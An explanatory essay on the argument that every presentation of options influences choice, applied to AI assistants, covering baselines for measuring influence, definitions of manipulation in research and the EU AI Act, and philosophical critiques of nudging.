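# The argument that no choice architecture is neutral, applied to AI systems

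## What the argument claims and why a baseline matters

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a person choosing among them, including their order, their wording and what happens if the person does nothing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in *Nudge* (2008), along with the much-disputed claim that no presentation of options is neutral, so whoever presents options to other people will influence what they choose. AI systems constantly present options when they rank search results, describe medical treatments and fill in details that the user left out. If the claim holds for them too, nobody can measure an AI system's influence by comparing its users with uninfluenced people, because people who do not use the system choose under some other presentation. This is a problem for definitions of manipulation that rely on such a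 comparison.

The standard example is a school cafeteria. Thaler and Sunstein imagine Carolyn, who runs food services for a large city school system and changes how the food is displayed without changing the menus. Some schools put desserts first, some put them last, and some give them a separate line. Some place French fries at eye level, and others place carrot sticks there. In the story, rearranging the food raises or lowers consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. Both Carolyn and the figure are invented, and the final edition of *Nudge* (2021) replaces the number with the word "noticeably", so the story is no evidence of how large such effects are. It illustrates the problem that Carolyn has to put the food in some order and now knows that the order affects what the children take.

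Carolyn's friends and coworkers suggest five policies. She could arrange the food to make the students best off, arrange it at random, try to get the children to pick what they would choose on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. Thaler and Sunstein argue that the third policy, which sounds neutral, would be hard to carry out because what the children choose depends on how she displays the food. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) makes a stronger claim, that if the arrangement significantly affects what customers select, their true preferences "do not formally exist". This was meant for areas in which people lack firm preferences to begin with, so it does not cover a child who would take the fries wherever they were placed.

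*Nudge* makes the general point with an example from building design. An architect has to put the bathrooms somewhere, and wherever they go, their location will affect which colleagues run into each other. Carolyn likewise has to put the carrots somewhere, and any placement will affect how many people choose them.

### The basic terms

An arrangement is one way of presenting a given set of options. The same menu can be presented with carrots at eye level or with fries there. Choice architecture, in the wide sense that the argument needs, covers every arrangement, including those nobody thought about. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a paper on nudges aimed at AI agents, defines it as deliberate design. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, keep it for settings that someone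 has modified knowing how the change would affect behaviour, and they call the wider class "choice environments". Both sides accept that every environment influences choice somehow, which Ivanković and Moles call true but trivial. The claim that somebody is always designing that influence is much stronger, so the difference in definitions matters to the argument.

A nudge is an arrangement meant to steer choice predictably without removing options or changing incentives much. Thaler and Sunstein add that people must be able to avoid it with little effort or expense, so putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge but banning junk food does not. They also speak of unintentional nudges, but the term is clearer if it covers only arrangements intended to steer.

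A default is what happens if a person makes no choice. The best-known case is the workplace pension. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* recounts Madrian and Shea's 2001 finding that automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%. An employer can instead use a required choice, which has no default and makes everyone tick a box before continuing. Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that even this can become a nudge by accident, because the form has to list either joining or declining first.

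A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently. Sunstein and Thaler report that people agree to a risky operation far more often when told that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead. Doctors are also susceptible to framing effects.

All of this has everyday counterparts in AI. Someone asks a shopping assistant for a kettle and gets a ranked list of five, one of which has to come first. A patient asks a chatbot about an operation, and the answer can say how many patients survive or how many die. A traveller tells an assistant to book a train for Friday without saying whether the ticket should be refundable, so the assistant has to choose or ask.

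### What a baseline does

To say that a system influenced someone is to compare what they did with what they would have done in some other situation, called the baseline. For example, if an assistant's list influenced a shopper to choose an expensive kettle, then in the baseline situation she would have chosen differently, or at least would have been less likely to choose that one. The amount of influence depends on the baseline, even when the person and the system stay the same, so a statement of influence is incomplete without one.

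The baseline for an outright lie is easy to find, because one can imagine the same conversation without the lie. It is harder to find a baseline for the order of a list, because any version of the list must have some order.

Many definitions of manipulation begin from a comparison of this kind. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the examples of tricking a patient into a procedure she would not otherwise have undergone and deceiving voters into backing a candidate they would not otherwise have backed. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act uses the same comparison. It covers the sale or use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and significant harm must follow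 or be reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) break the article into four conditions, all of which must hold. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article does not define "otherwise". The natural reading is the same system without the offending technique, which may be enough for a deceptive technique. But it does not resolve a complaint about how a list steers people, because removing one order means replacing it with another.

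Other definitions try to avoid the comparison. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts an output as manipulative if it is likely to persuade by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. An auditor can spot a misrepresentation without asking what the user would have done, but "degrade" still implies a comparison, since decision-making has to degrade from some level. The indifference criterion, which the philosopher Michael Klenk proposed and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to AI, needs no baseline. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain it. A video site's "watch next" suggestion is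 manipulative if its function is to get the viewer to watch more and not to show them a reason to watch. The criterion does not measure how much the suggestion changed the viewer's behavior, which anyone choosing between two designs will usually also want to know.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave an early statement of the difficulty. Its table of obstacles to experiments on AI manipulation includes an entry headed "Baselines". According to that entry, any interaction with a system will probably change the user, but it would be wrong to hold the recommender (the program that selects what she sees) responsible for changes that she brings about herself or wants. The paper therefore describes the choice of what to compare her with as a puzzle. It rates the difficulty as high for audits of deployed systems and for laboratory experiments,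 the two kinds of study that involve real people. It gives no rating for simulated users, presumably because a programmer can run the same simulated user twice, once with the system and once without.

Elsewhere in the paper they consider some possible baselines. The simplest is the user's state before she used the system, which makes every significant change suspect. But people change anyway, and this baseline would count against a news recommender that kept its readers well informed. Other researchers have tried to estimate "natural shifts", the changes a user would have gone through with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean posts in random order, posts sorted newest first, a competitor's recommender, or staying off such platforms altogether, and there is no reason to expect the same estimate from each. Natural shifts can also be unwelcome. Carroll and colleagues ask what to say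 if users would have become more polarised without the system. A recommender that kept them as they were would then count as a strong influence, and on some definitions as a harmful one. Formal models of AI agents often use a system that does nothing as the baseline, which has its own difficulties.

### Three senses of "neutral"

The word "neutral" has at least three meanings in this dispute, which causes part of the confusion. An arrangement is influence-free if it has no effect on choice. It is even-handed if it doesn't favour one option or side over another. It is unplanned if nobody designed it with its effect on choice in mind. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but an arrangement can easily have one of these properties and lack the other two.

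Carolyn could also arrange the food at random. Thaler and Sunstein grant that this is "in one sense neutral". It is even-handed, because a lottery gives every dish the same chance of the best place. But each school still ends up with a particular order that influences what children eat, and the children at some schools will eat less healthily than those at others. The arrangement is also planned, since Carolyn would hold the lottery because she knows that order matters.

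Suppose kitchen staff who have never heard of Carolyn's experiment set the food out as it comes off the van, desserts first. The desserts get the best place and the children respond to it, though nobody planned the effect. *Nudge* gives pay schedules as a less obvious example. An employer who pays every two weeks instead of monthly may be surprised to find that staff save more, because two months a year have three paydays.

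An arrangement can be partial and deliberate without influencing what someone chooses. A shopping site puts its own brand of batteries at the top of the page to sell more of them, but a customer who came for a different brand scrolls past and buys the one she came for. Koralus thinks cases without much influence are common. He argues that researchers have to work hard to find systematic framing effects of any size, and that for many choices a large class of equivalent descriptions will give roughly the same results on average.

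When Thaler and Sunstein write that there is no "neutral" design, they mean that every design influences people. They acknowledge that institutions can aim at other kinds of neutrality, for instance by choosing at random or by working out what most people want. A company's ranking can therefore be fair even if they are right, so showing that it is fair does not refute them.

### Two orders and a missing number

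In a hypothetical example, an assistant offers many users two options, A and B, and randomly chooses which to list first. When A is first, 70% of users choose A, and when B is first, 40% do. The gap of 30 percentage points can be measured, but this measurement can't determine how much of the gap is due to each order.

Write *b* for the percentage of users who would choose A if order had no influence on them. Listing A first then has an effect of 70 − *b* points, and listing B first has an effect of 40 − *b*. Subtract the second from the first and *b* drops out:

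(70 − *b*) − (40 − *b*) = 30

The equation holds for any value of *b*. If *b* is 40, listing A first accounts for the whole 30-point difference and listing B first has no influence. If *b* is 70, listing B first accounts for all of it. If *b* is 55, each order shifts the result 15 points in its own direction. Tossing a coin to set the order for each user also gives an average of 55, but this doesn't establish that *b* is 55, because every user still sees one option above the other. A million more users would make the 70 and the 40 more precise but wouldn't help determine *b*. Putting the options side by side might give a new figure, say 52%, but that is a third arrangement, with one option on the left and the other on the right.

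If nobody picks an option because it comes second, the figures imply that 40% of users choose A in either order, 30% choose B in either order, and the remaining 30% choose whichever comes first. The order did not influence the 70% whose choice stays the same. What the other 30% would have chosen otherwise depends on which alternative one has in mind. Sunstein and Thaler's remark about preferences that do not formally exist fits this last group, which is a minority in this example.

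A company that switches from listing B first to listing A first moves 30 users in every 100 to option A. A regulator who can say which order the company ought to have used can measure the company's influence relative to that order. But these numbers can't be used to measure its influence relative to no influence at all.

There are three positions on what baseline, if any, to judge influence against. According to the inevitability argument, influence as such is not grounds for objection, because some influence on choice is unavoidable. Opponents of this argument hold that designed influence differs morally from unplanned influence, which would let the unplanned situation serve as the baseline. The third position is that influence should be measured from the least influential option instead of an influence-free baseline. This option is the available arrangement that moves choices least by some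 stated measure.

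## The case that every arrangement influences choice

The inevitability argument grew out of routine administrative decisions. When a change in US tax law let employees pay for workplace parking out of pre-tax income, the University of Chicago switched everyone to pre-tax payment unless they told the payroll department otherwise. It could instead have asked people to return a form to make the switch. Sunstein and Thaler, who both taught there, point out that standard economic theory predicts the same result either way, because parking cost up to $1,200 a year and returning a form takes almost no effort. They suspect that under the second policy many professors, probably including themselves, would still have the form somewhere in their offices and would be paying too much. That is a guess, but the university had to adopt one policy or the other.

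### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who offers people a set of options has to offer it in some arrangement.
2. In many areas of life, what people choose depends partly on the arrangement.
3. In those areas, therefore, whoever offers the options will influence what people choose, whichever arrangement they adopt.
4. An objection to influence as such therefore applies to every available arrangement.
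5. An objection that applies to every available arrangement gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.
6. So influence as such is no ground for objecting to an arrangement, and people have to compare arrangements on other grounds.

In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein (2015) grants that people may have good reason to be wary when governments nudge, or to reject particular nudges, but he thinks it pointless to object to nudging in general. Thaler and Sunstein also say that people should judge an arrangement by whether it makes the choosers better off. That recommendation does not follow from the six steps, so it needs its own defence.

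Thaler bluntly defended the first premise in 2010 in *The Argument Clinic*, part of a debate in Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. His opponent, the economist Glen Whitman, had proposed setting defaults by "customary expectations". Thaler replied with the psychologist Shane Frederick's example of choosing a sign for a river where people swim. The sign can describe the danger accurately with either a tiny percentage or a picture of corpses. Custom is little help if nobody has ever put up a sign, or if someone has since begun dumping hazardous waste upstream. "You must choose something, including not having a sign", Thaler wrote, adding that this is what he and Sunstein mean by inevitability.

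The second premise is an empirical claim, and Sunstein and Thaler made it more cautiously in 2003 than the slogan about neutral design suggests. They wrote that planners influence preferences "in certain domains and across a certain range". Most adults know which ice cream they like, and a shop that made asparagus flavour the default would annoy them without changing what they eat. Sunstein and Thaler say that people with such settled tastes "will not even be influenced by default rules". So the argument covers choices in which people are unsure, inattentive or slow to act. Experiments are needed to determine how many choices are like that and how much an arrangement affects them.

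In those areas, the obvious ways to avoid influencing people also influence them. An employer can replace the pension default with a required choice, but Sunstein and Thaler reply that this has its own effect, since it led more employees to enrol than asking them to opt in did, and fewer than automatic enrolment did. It also forces a decision on employees who would rather not make one. Another option is to give people accurate information and let them decide. Benartzi and Thaler tried this with pension savers dividing their money between two funds. Savers shown the funds' yearly returns put about 40 percent into shares, while those shown thirty-year returns calculated from the same data put in 90 percent.

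The step from "every arrangement influences people" to "influence gives no reason to prefer one" is less secure. Sunstein and Thaler say that because opt-in and opt-out pensions both alter choices, neither is the more objectionable form of meddling. But one policy can alter choices far more than the other, and a critic who dislikes influence could then prefer the weaker one. Their best reply is that the number needed to compare the two is missing, as in the example of options A and B, where the results for the two orders could not show which order had more influence. This reply fails if there is another way to rank arrangements by their influence, as supporters of the least influential option hope.

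### Four claims of inevitability

Thaler and Sunstein have at various times called paternalism, nudging and choice architecture unavoidable. These claims rest on a simpler one, that the setting in which people choose always has some influence on them. Ivanković and Moles complain that the argument's main proponents use these claims almost interchangeably, so they assess each one separately.

The claim that paternalism is inevitable is false by its proponents' own definition. The 2003 article calls a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make those people better off. Ivanković and Moles retell the cafeteria story with four strategies for Carolyn, who arranges the food. Only two are paternalistic: steering the students towards what she thinks is best for them, or towards what they think is best for themselves. She can avoid paternalism by maximising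 profit or arranging the food at random.

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), a short companion to the longer article, Thaler and Sunstein reached the opposite conclusion by using "paternalism" in a second sense. They wrote that paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices" is often unavoidable. By that standard, a cafeteria manager who gives the best shelf to whichever supplier pays the largest bribe is a paternalist, because the placement affects what customers choose.

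The philosopher Jamie Kelly, in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, considers a more charitable reading, that paternalism is the only option left once the planner has ruled out anything morally intolerable, and shows that this is false too. Suppose the director of a cafeteria in Ohio has one prominent spot and can give it to Chilean sea bass with salad or to a farm-fresh egg sandwich. The fish is better for her customers' health, but transporting it that far is bad for the environment. It would be morally acceptable for her to choose the sandwich for the sake of people who will never eat there. Sunstein and Thaler call defaults meant to benefit third parties, such as presumed consent to organ donation, "libertarian benevolence" and distinguish them from paternalism.

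Kelly notes that *Nudge* drops the explicit claim that paternalism is inevitable. Sunstein returned to the claim in his 2013 lectures, *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, where he calls choice architecture "(and hence a form of paternalism)" inevitable.

Whether nudging is inevitable depends on the definition. Kelly accepts that planners cannot avoid nudging in the wide sense used in *Nudge*, which requires no intention to steer. Ivanković and Moles disagree, arguing that Carolyn, who runs the school cafeterias in *Nudge*, could put the desserts so far away that her influence was no longer easy to resist, and then she would not be nudging. If a nudge has to be meant to steer, nudging is avoidable for a simpler reason, because kitchen staff who set the food out as it comes off the van are not nudging anyone.

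Sunstein (2014), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, broadens "nudge" to include natural influences: "Nature itself nudges; so does the weather". A downpour does lead commuters to take taxis. But if rain can nudge, calling nudging inevitable only means that people's surroundings affect them, which critics of nudging never denied.

Whether choice architecture is inevitable depends on how the term is defined. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, points out that every shop has a layout and every menu an order. Television channels also need numbers, and people are more likely to watch channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, although switching takes no effort. Nobody who offers options can avoid choice architecture if the term covers any arrangement, but people routinely avoid it if the term covers only arrangements that someone has modified with their effects in mind. Ivanković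 and Moles defend a narrower claim, that choice architecture is inevitable for designers who can reliably predict what each arrangement will do. That claim is part of the dispute over designed and accidental influence.

That leaves the influence of the setting, which both sides accept and which Ivanković and Moles think too trivial to support much. It is enough for the six steps, provided that somebody has to arrange the options and that the arrangement can affect the choice. It also creates the baseline problem, because there is no uninfluenced figure whether a designer chose the order or it resulted from a delivery. But it does not excuse anyone who steers people deliberately, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually does not excuse a poisoner. A supporter of the argument can answer that the poisoner could have left the victim alone, while Carolyn cannot leave the children's choices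 alone. That answer depends on the claim that leaving the food where it is would also be a way of influencing them.

### Whether leaving things alone is doing nothing

Sunstein criticised the idea of a natural starting point long before he wrote about cafeterias. His article "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) is named after *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The Court went on to reject minimum wages and other protections for workers until the late 1930s. According to *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003), Sunstein argued that the justices' main error was to treat the market under the common law, the judge-made rules of property and contract, as part of nature and use it as the baseline for judging state action. Against that baseline, a minimum wage was interference, while the rules that had produced the existing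 wages did not look like government action at all. Bernstein notes that scholars still disagree about what the Court got wrong, but the point about baselines does not depend on the history.

Sunstein and Thaler use the same reasoning in their work on nudges. They write that no law of nature sets a worker's pension contribution at zero percent of earnings unless the worker asks for more. To make the case about governments, they use a passage by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed about a car accident. If the victim has to bear the loss, "it is not because God so ordained it". The state has given the driver who caused the injury a right not to pay, and it will step in if the victim's friends try to collect by force. Employment law likewise has to presume either that employers can dismiss workers at will or that they need a cause. Under either presumption, one side has to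 buy the right from the other.

This casts doubt on the distinction between acts and omissions, at least for governments. A legislature that leaves a rule in place has done more than fail to act, because its courts and police enforce the rule every day. In his 2016 reply to critics, Sunstein adds that the same laws forbid people to settle disputes by taking matters into their own hands. According to Thaler and Sunstein, people miss this because the starting point usually looks so natural that they don't notice its effect on their preferences.

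The claim that doing nothing influences choice is weaker for people who are not in charge of the setting. An authority that manages a riverbank and puts up no sign has decided what swimmers will know. A passer-by who says nothing has hardly arranged the swimmers' options, and it would be odd to count that silence as an influence in the same way as a lie. It can also be legitimate to use a baseline even though none is natural. A court can measure a new law against the old one because people made plans around the old one, and a regulator can likewise compare a ranking with last year's version. But they have to give a reason for their choice of baseline, and "this is how things were before anyone interfered" is not a good reason if somebody had already arranged them.

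### Better off, as judged by themselves

If there is no uninfluenced state to measure from, we need another standard for telling good arrangements from bad ones. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* aims to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves" (their italics). In their short 2003 article, they had instead wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible, and they refused to assume that whatever people choose is good for them. Thaler later said that they were so explicit in the book partly because some libertarians had misunderstood the older wording.

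In the exchange with Whitman, Thaler proposed renaming the policy "Best Guess". The designer picks the arrangement that seems closest to what people would want if they knew the subject well and had time to think it over. A satellite navigation system, one of Sunstein's favourite examples, similarly proposes a route to the destination the driver has chosen, and the driver can ignore it.

A designer can apply this standard by comparing how people fare under one arrangement with how they fare under another, without knowing how they would have chosen under no arrangement at all. But the standard doesn't measure influence. Suppose one shopping assistant's list moves half its users to a better kettle and a second assistant's list moves almost nobody. The first list is better by this standard, but an auditor can't use the standard to work out how much either list steers its users.

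Kelly argues that research on framing and defaults cannot show that the choosers' welfare is the right standard. In her example, a legislator drafting a referendum can ask voters to raise property taxes by 2 percent over last year or to maintain the same 2 percent rate of increase as in previous years. People tend to dislike departures from the status quo, so the second wording will probably win more votes, but the research doesn't establish which result the legislator should want. If she believes that lower taxes would be good for the voters, concern for their welfare favours the first wording. If she believes that higher taxes would help the poorest citizens, who in Kelly's example tend not to vote, justice may favour the second.

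Kelly also considers whether people with power over others' choices owe those others a special duty. A utilitarian would say their duty is to everyone affected. So a critic can accept all six steps of the inevitability argument and still reject the welfare standard that usually comes with it.

### The circularity objection

Another difficulty with the standard is that people's judgment of whether they are better off may depend on the arrangement they are judging. Sunstein and Thaler's own article illustrates this with a study of law students. One group imagined a job with two weeks of guaranteed holiday and said how much salary they would give up for two more. Their median answer was $6,000. The other group imagined that the law gave them the two extra weeks unless they waived them, and said how much an employer would have to pay for the waiver. Their median answer was $13,000.

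Suppose an employer will buy or sell the two weeks for $10,000. The typical student who starts without them will not pay that much, and the typical student who starts with them will not sell at that price. Each keeps the default and is right to do so by their own judgment. An employer trying to choose the default that students would judge better for themselves therefore gets a different answer from each group.

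More careful questioning may not remove the influence of how a question is posed. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which researchers asked people what they would pay for safer road travel. The researchers raised or lowered a starting figure until they found the least and the most that each person might pay. They varied the starting figure to check that it made little difference, but it made a large one. For a cut of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly risk of death, people who began at £25 would pay at most £149, while those who began at £75 would pay at least £232.

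In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler proposed, as one rule of thumb, that planners copy what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly. They conceded that circularity "dooms" this approach if the majority's choice itself depends on the starting point, but argued that the choice often does not. For example, hardly any ordinary worker would put 30 percent of their pay into a pension, whatever the form looked like, so a planner can rule that default out. Economists have since tried to recover preferences more systematically from the choices people make under several arrangements.

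Where the majority has no stable view, they suggest either requiring people to choose, which is itself an arrangement with its own effects, or picking the default that the fewest people reject. In their invented example of the second approach, 10 percent of drivers opt out when the law presumes that they will donate their organs, and 30 percent opt in when it presumes that they will not. The first rule looks better because fewer people depart from it. But if the people who opt out or in have firm views and would make the same choice under either rule, then 30 percent want to donate, 10 percent do not, and the remaining 60 percent go along with whatever the law presumes. The test compares only the first two groups, so it doesn't show what the majority wants.

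Real pension data give more reason for caution. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment put 3 percent of an employee's pay into a money market fund by default. Sunstein and Thaler report that 61 percent of employees ended up with exactly that package, which only 1 percent had chosen before it became the default. They say that a low opt-out rate supports the case for a default but doesn't prove it.

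Whitman and his fellow economist Mario Rizzo have pressed the objection further, arguing that if people form their preferences in the course of choosing, an analyst has no fixed standard outside the choice by which to judge the result. Sunstein replied in 2016 by listing seven things that might happen to a man called Jones. For example, Jones buys the more expensive of two identical radios. He orders fish tacos out of habit, having forgotten that he no longer likes them. He picks a health plan that is worse than another in several ways and better in none. He spends five years intending to join his employer's pension scheme next month. Sunstein thinks it is easy in such cases to say what would make Jones better off by his own judgment. Sunstein believes the harder cases call for more research, and he sees no reason to abandon that standard because of them.

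Sunstein's reply succeeds against the claim that the standard never works. It does not answer the strongest form of the objection, because he chose cases in which Jones's view stays the same however anyone presents the options. Some hard cases concern time more than presentation. The philosopher Francesco Guala and the economist Luigi Mittone describe a young John who is happy to eat, spend and skip exercise, and an old John who is miserable as a result. Both judge for themselves, and they disagree. Sunstein admits that such conflicts are difficult and calls for more work on them.

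It therefore matters why an arrangement has its effect. Sunstein and Thaler list several possible reasons, including inertia, the suggestion that a default is what sensible people do, and a lack of firm preferences. They say that which explanation is right "does not greatly matter" for their purposes. It doesn't matter for showing that defaults influence people, but it does matter for the standard they propose. A professor who never returned the parking form would still say she preferred the larger payslip if she saw both. The law students have no such preference, and what they say about the holiday depends on whether they already have it.

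## The case that designed influence differs from accidental influence

In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that every setting influences what people choose, but they object to deliberate steering. Till Grüne-Yanoff published a similar critique of nudging in 2012. If kitchen staff set out desserts first because the desserts came off the van first, the children eat more dessert, but nobody has steered them. A manager who puts desserts first to sell more of them is steering the children. If that difference matters morally, critics can object to steering without objecting to every arrangement, and the unplanned setting might serve as the baseline for judging the planned one.

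### Steering as the will of another person

*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length Hausman and Welch's comparison of two things an employer might do. If she sets up a voluntary pension plan where there was none, her employees save more, mainly because they have a new option. If she designs a plan around what she knows about the limits of their decision-making, for instance by setting a default that they are unlikely to change, they also save more, but she has pushed them by means other than giving them reasons. Hausman and Welch say that this reduces the employees' autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation, even though it leaves all their options open.

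They think steering of this kind can be worse than open force. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has at least decided to comply. If the government instead flashed "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice, and it worked, they would have cleaner teeth but less control over their own thinking. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as overt coercion.

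Hausman and Welch argue that calculated shaping of people's choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", even where an unplanned setting would have swayed people just as much. They grant that the position of the dishes in Carolyn's school cafeteria would have affected some students however she displayed the food, and that shaping nobody can avoid must be permissible. They also see little threat in cooling-off periods and required choices, which counteract people's foibles without pushing them towards either option. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, call such measures "heuristics-blocking" and note that most of the ethical dispute concerns nudges that trigger mental shortcuts.

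The objection concerns the reason for the influence, not the amount. Two cafeterias could have identical layouts and sales, and only one of them would be open to the objection. An auditor could not tell which by measuring what the children ate, and would have to find out why somebody put the food where it is.

Hausman and Welch accept that even an honest persuader may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. But they see a huge difference in aim between offering someone facts and valid arguments, and exploiting their inattention. The same distinction could apply to a chatbot, whose tone will always have some effect, but only if somebody can say what the chatbot's aim is.

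Grüne-Yanoff bases the objection on republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls this "alien control", meaning that one agent has power to influence another's life and the other does not control that power. A person who controls the interference remains free. Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives a partner the key to the candy cabinet and can have it back on 24 hours' notice. Grüne-Yanoff thinks citizens have no comparable control over a government that nudges them, so the mandate to nudge reduces their liberty even before any official acts on it.

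Schmidt accepts the republican standard and argues that governments can meet it if their nudges are transparent and under democratic control. Citizens need not supervise every nudge, just as a rider whose horse is already going the right way can do nothing and still be in control, because she would pull on the reins if it turned. Schmidt adds that private companies already nudge people opaquely and without democratic control, so those who fear alien control should often want more public nudging to contain it. Elections may not give citizens that much control over the design of a form, but on Schmidt's view it matters less whether somebody designed an arrangement and more who can get it changed.

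The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein in The New York Review of Books, agrees that choices always have some structure, whether by design or at random, but his complaint is about self-respect. A nudger who moves the best dishes to the top of the menu takes advantage of Waldron's habit of ordering the first item and does nothing to cure it. He wishes someone would make him a better chooser instead. *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, a reply by the philosopher Joseph Heath in In Due Course, points out that a forgetful person can lean tomorrow's papers against the front door. This doesn't improve his memory, but it hardly makes him less autonomous. People also rely on their partners for willpower, and Heath thinks the important question is whether they would endorse the influence.

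Heath's reply works better for the papers than for the menu, because the forgetful person put the papers there himself. One reader commented under the post that what people would endorse is not the same as what they do endorse. The reader also doubted Waldron's side, because it seemed odd that officials respect people's dignity if they arrange a choice carelessly but offend it if they think about the effects. Engineers design aircraft cockpits around human weaknesses, and nobody thinks this insults the pilots.

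### Thinking one's way out

The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objected in 2005 that the arrangement of options inevitably influences people only while they remain subject to "these irrational influences". He cited experiments in which asking people to give reasons for their choices reduced the effect of describing the options as gains or losses. If that works generally, a designer can make the arrangement matter less by prompting people to think, instead of steering them one way or the other.

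Ivanković and Moles don't dispute the evidence. They imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how the layout can influence food choices and has her staff ask students to think about their reasons. Jeff, a high school senior, reads the posters for several days and takes the advice. Then he starts worrying about his finals and his social life and stops noticing the posters, and soon the layout affects his lunch again. Jeff has only so much attention, which counts against saying that he had his chance and let Carolyn take over. If every shop and website also asked him to reflect, he could not do so everywhere. In any one setting, some people will be thinking carefully and the arrangement will sway others.

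Barton and Grüne-Yanoff explain that a person can avoid a nudge only if she knows about it, and knowing that such nudges exist in general may not be enough. She may need to know about the specific nudge she faces. She also needs to be able to turn her attention to it and resist it. If a shopping assistant warned its users once, at sign-up, that the order of its lists might influence them, the warning would do little to meet these conditions.

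Mitchell's point is more persuasive for rare and serious decisions. A patient whose doctor asks why she wants an operation will probably think carefully about her answer, but few people would do the same when buying a kettle. The experiments he cites found that giving reasons can reduce framing effects, so framing may still have some influence even on people who reflect.

### Old cities and new assistants

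Koralus applies the dispute to AI agents. He accepts that some choices need a default, because people don't have enough attention to consider every choice actively. But he denies that this makes choice architecture inevitable in any substantive sense. He compares the claim to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities. Many old cities got their layout gradually, as people built in response to various constraints. One could stretch "urban planning" to cover these cities, just as one could call uncharted parts of the Amazon rainforest "garden architecture", but Koralus doesn't see what anyone would gain by it.

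This is a good objection to the wording of the inevitability claim, but it does not show that unplanned settings have less influence. A crooked medieval street still affects which shops people walk past. Little in an AI assistant resembles an old city, since a company built the assistant recently and can change how it lists options next week.

Koralus's next objection concerns acts and omissions. Sunstein has suggested that the distinction between them may be incoherent, and without it a default that someone merely leaves in place is as much a nudge as one designed by behavioural scientists. Koralus replies that even if individuals can do without the distinction, a government can't unless it is totalitarian. A liberal government has to leave people free to do many things that it has no right to do itself, such as recruiting members for a church. This is right as a limit on what the state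 may take over, but it helps less when officials have to design something themselves, because a tax office that prints a form has to put the boxes in some order. Koralus has shown that having to set some defaults does not entitle a government to rearrange whatever choices it likes.

Koralus also prefers evolved arrangements for a reason that does not depend on anyone's will. Markets and science correct themselves, he argues, because many people respond separately to what they find. A planned default may be correct today and still leave people less able to cope when circumstances change. For much of the twentieth century, employees commonly had pensions tied to their final salary, so it made sense to accept what the employer offered without much thought. When pensions changed, the same habit became costly. Automatic enrolment helps people who still have the habit, but it could fail them if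 the index funds that default plans favour became a bad investment. Koralus would therefore judge a default partly by its effect on people's ability to adapt, which can't be measured by counting how many people enrol this year.

AI makes nudging more consequential because it could tailor nudges to each person, as Sunstein has suggested. Koralus sees the appeal, citing research on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had little effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were mainly supposed to help, and a stronger effect on people who did not need them and disliked them. Tailoring might correct this, but few people would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they hated. Koralus concludes that many such nudges make sense only if someone other than the user has significant control over the system.

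Tailored nudges are also harder to contest because each person sees something different, which leaves people without the shared experience that lets them argue in public about a label they all see. Koralus imagines a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" and expects it to be about as useful as a cookie banner.

Koralus also worries about how many decisions an assistant could affect. A cafeteria influences lunch, but people may consult an assistant about almost anything, including whether to keep relying on it. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an assistant involved in most of them could change the standards by which they judge it. Centralized criteria would also attract outsiders who want to exploit them, and agencies already sell services that help clients appear in ChatGPT's answers. Koralus presents these as risks and gives no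 figures for how much any assistant steers its users.

### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus wants developers to model assistants on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have considered the main questions and then lets them reach their own view. He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A person has reached it if considering any further question from an appropriate range would not change her judgment.

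Koralus gives the example of a hungry person in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. If he stopped to think about his diet and the delivery time, he would probably order the same thing. But if the delivery app displays a large sign showing what is most popular in the area, and he orders that for fear of missing out, a little questioning would probably change his mind. Koralus thinks the sign has interfered with a quick way of choosing that was working well for this customer, even though the sign removed no options and may have been accurate.

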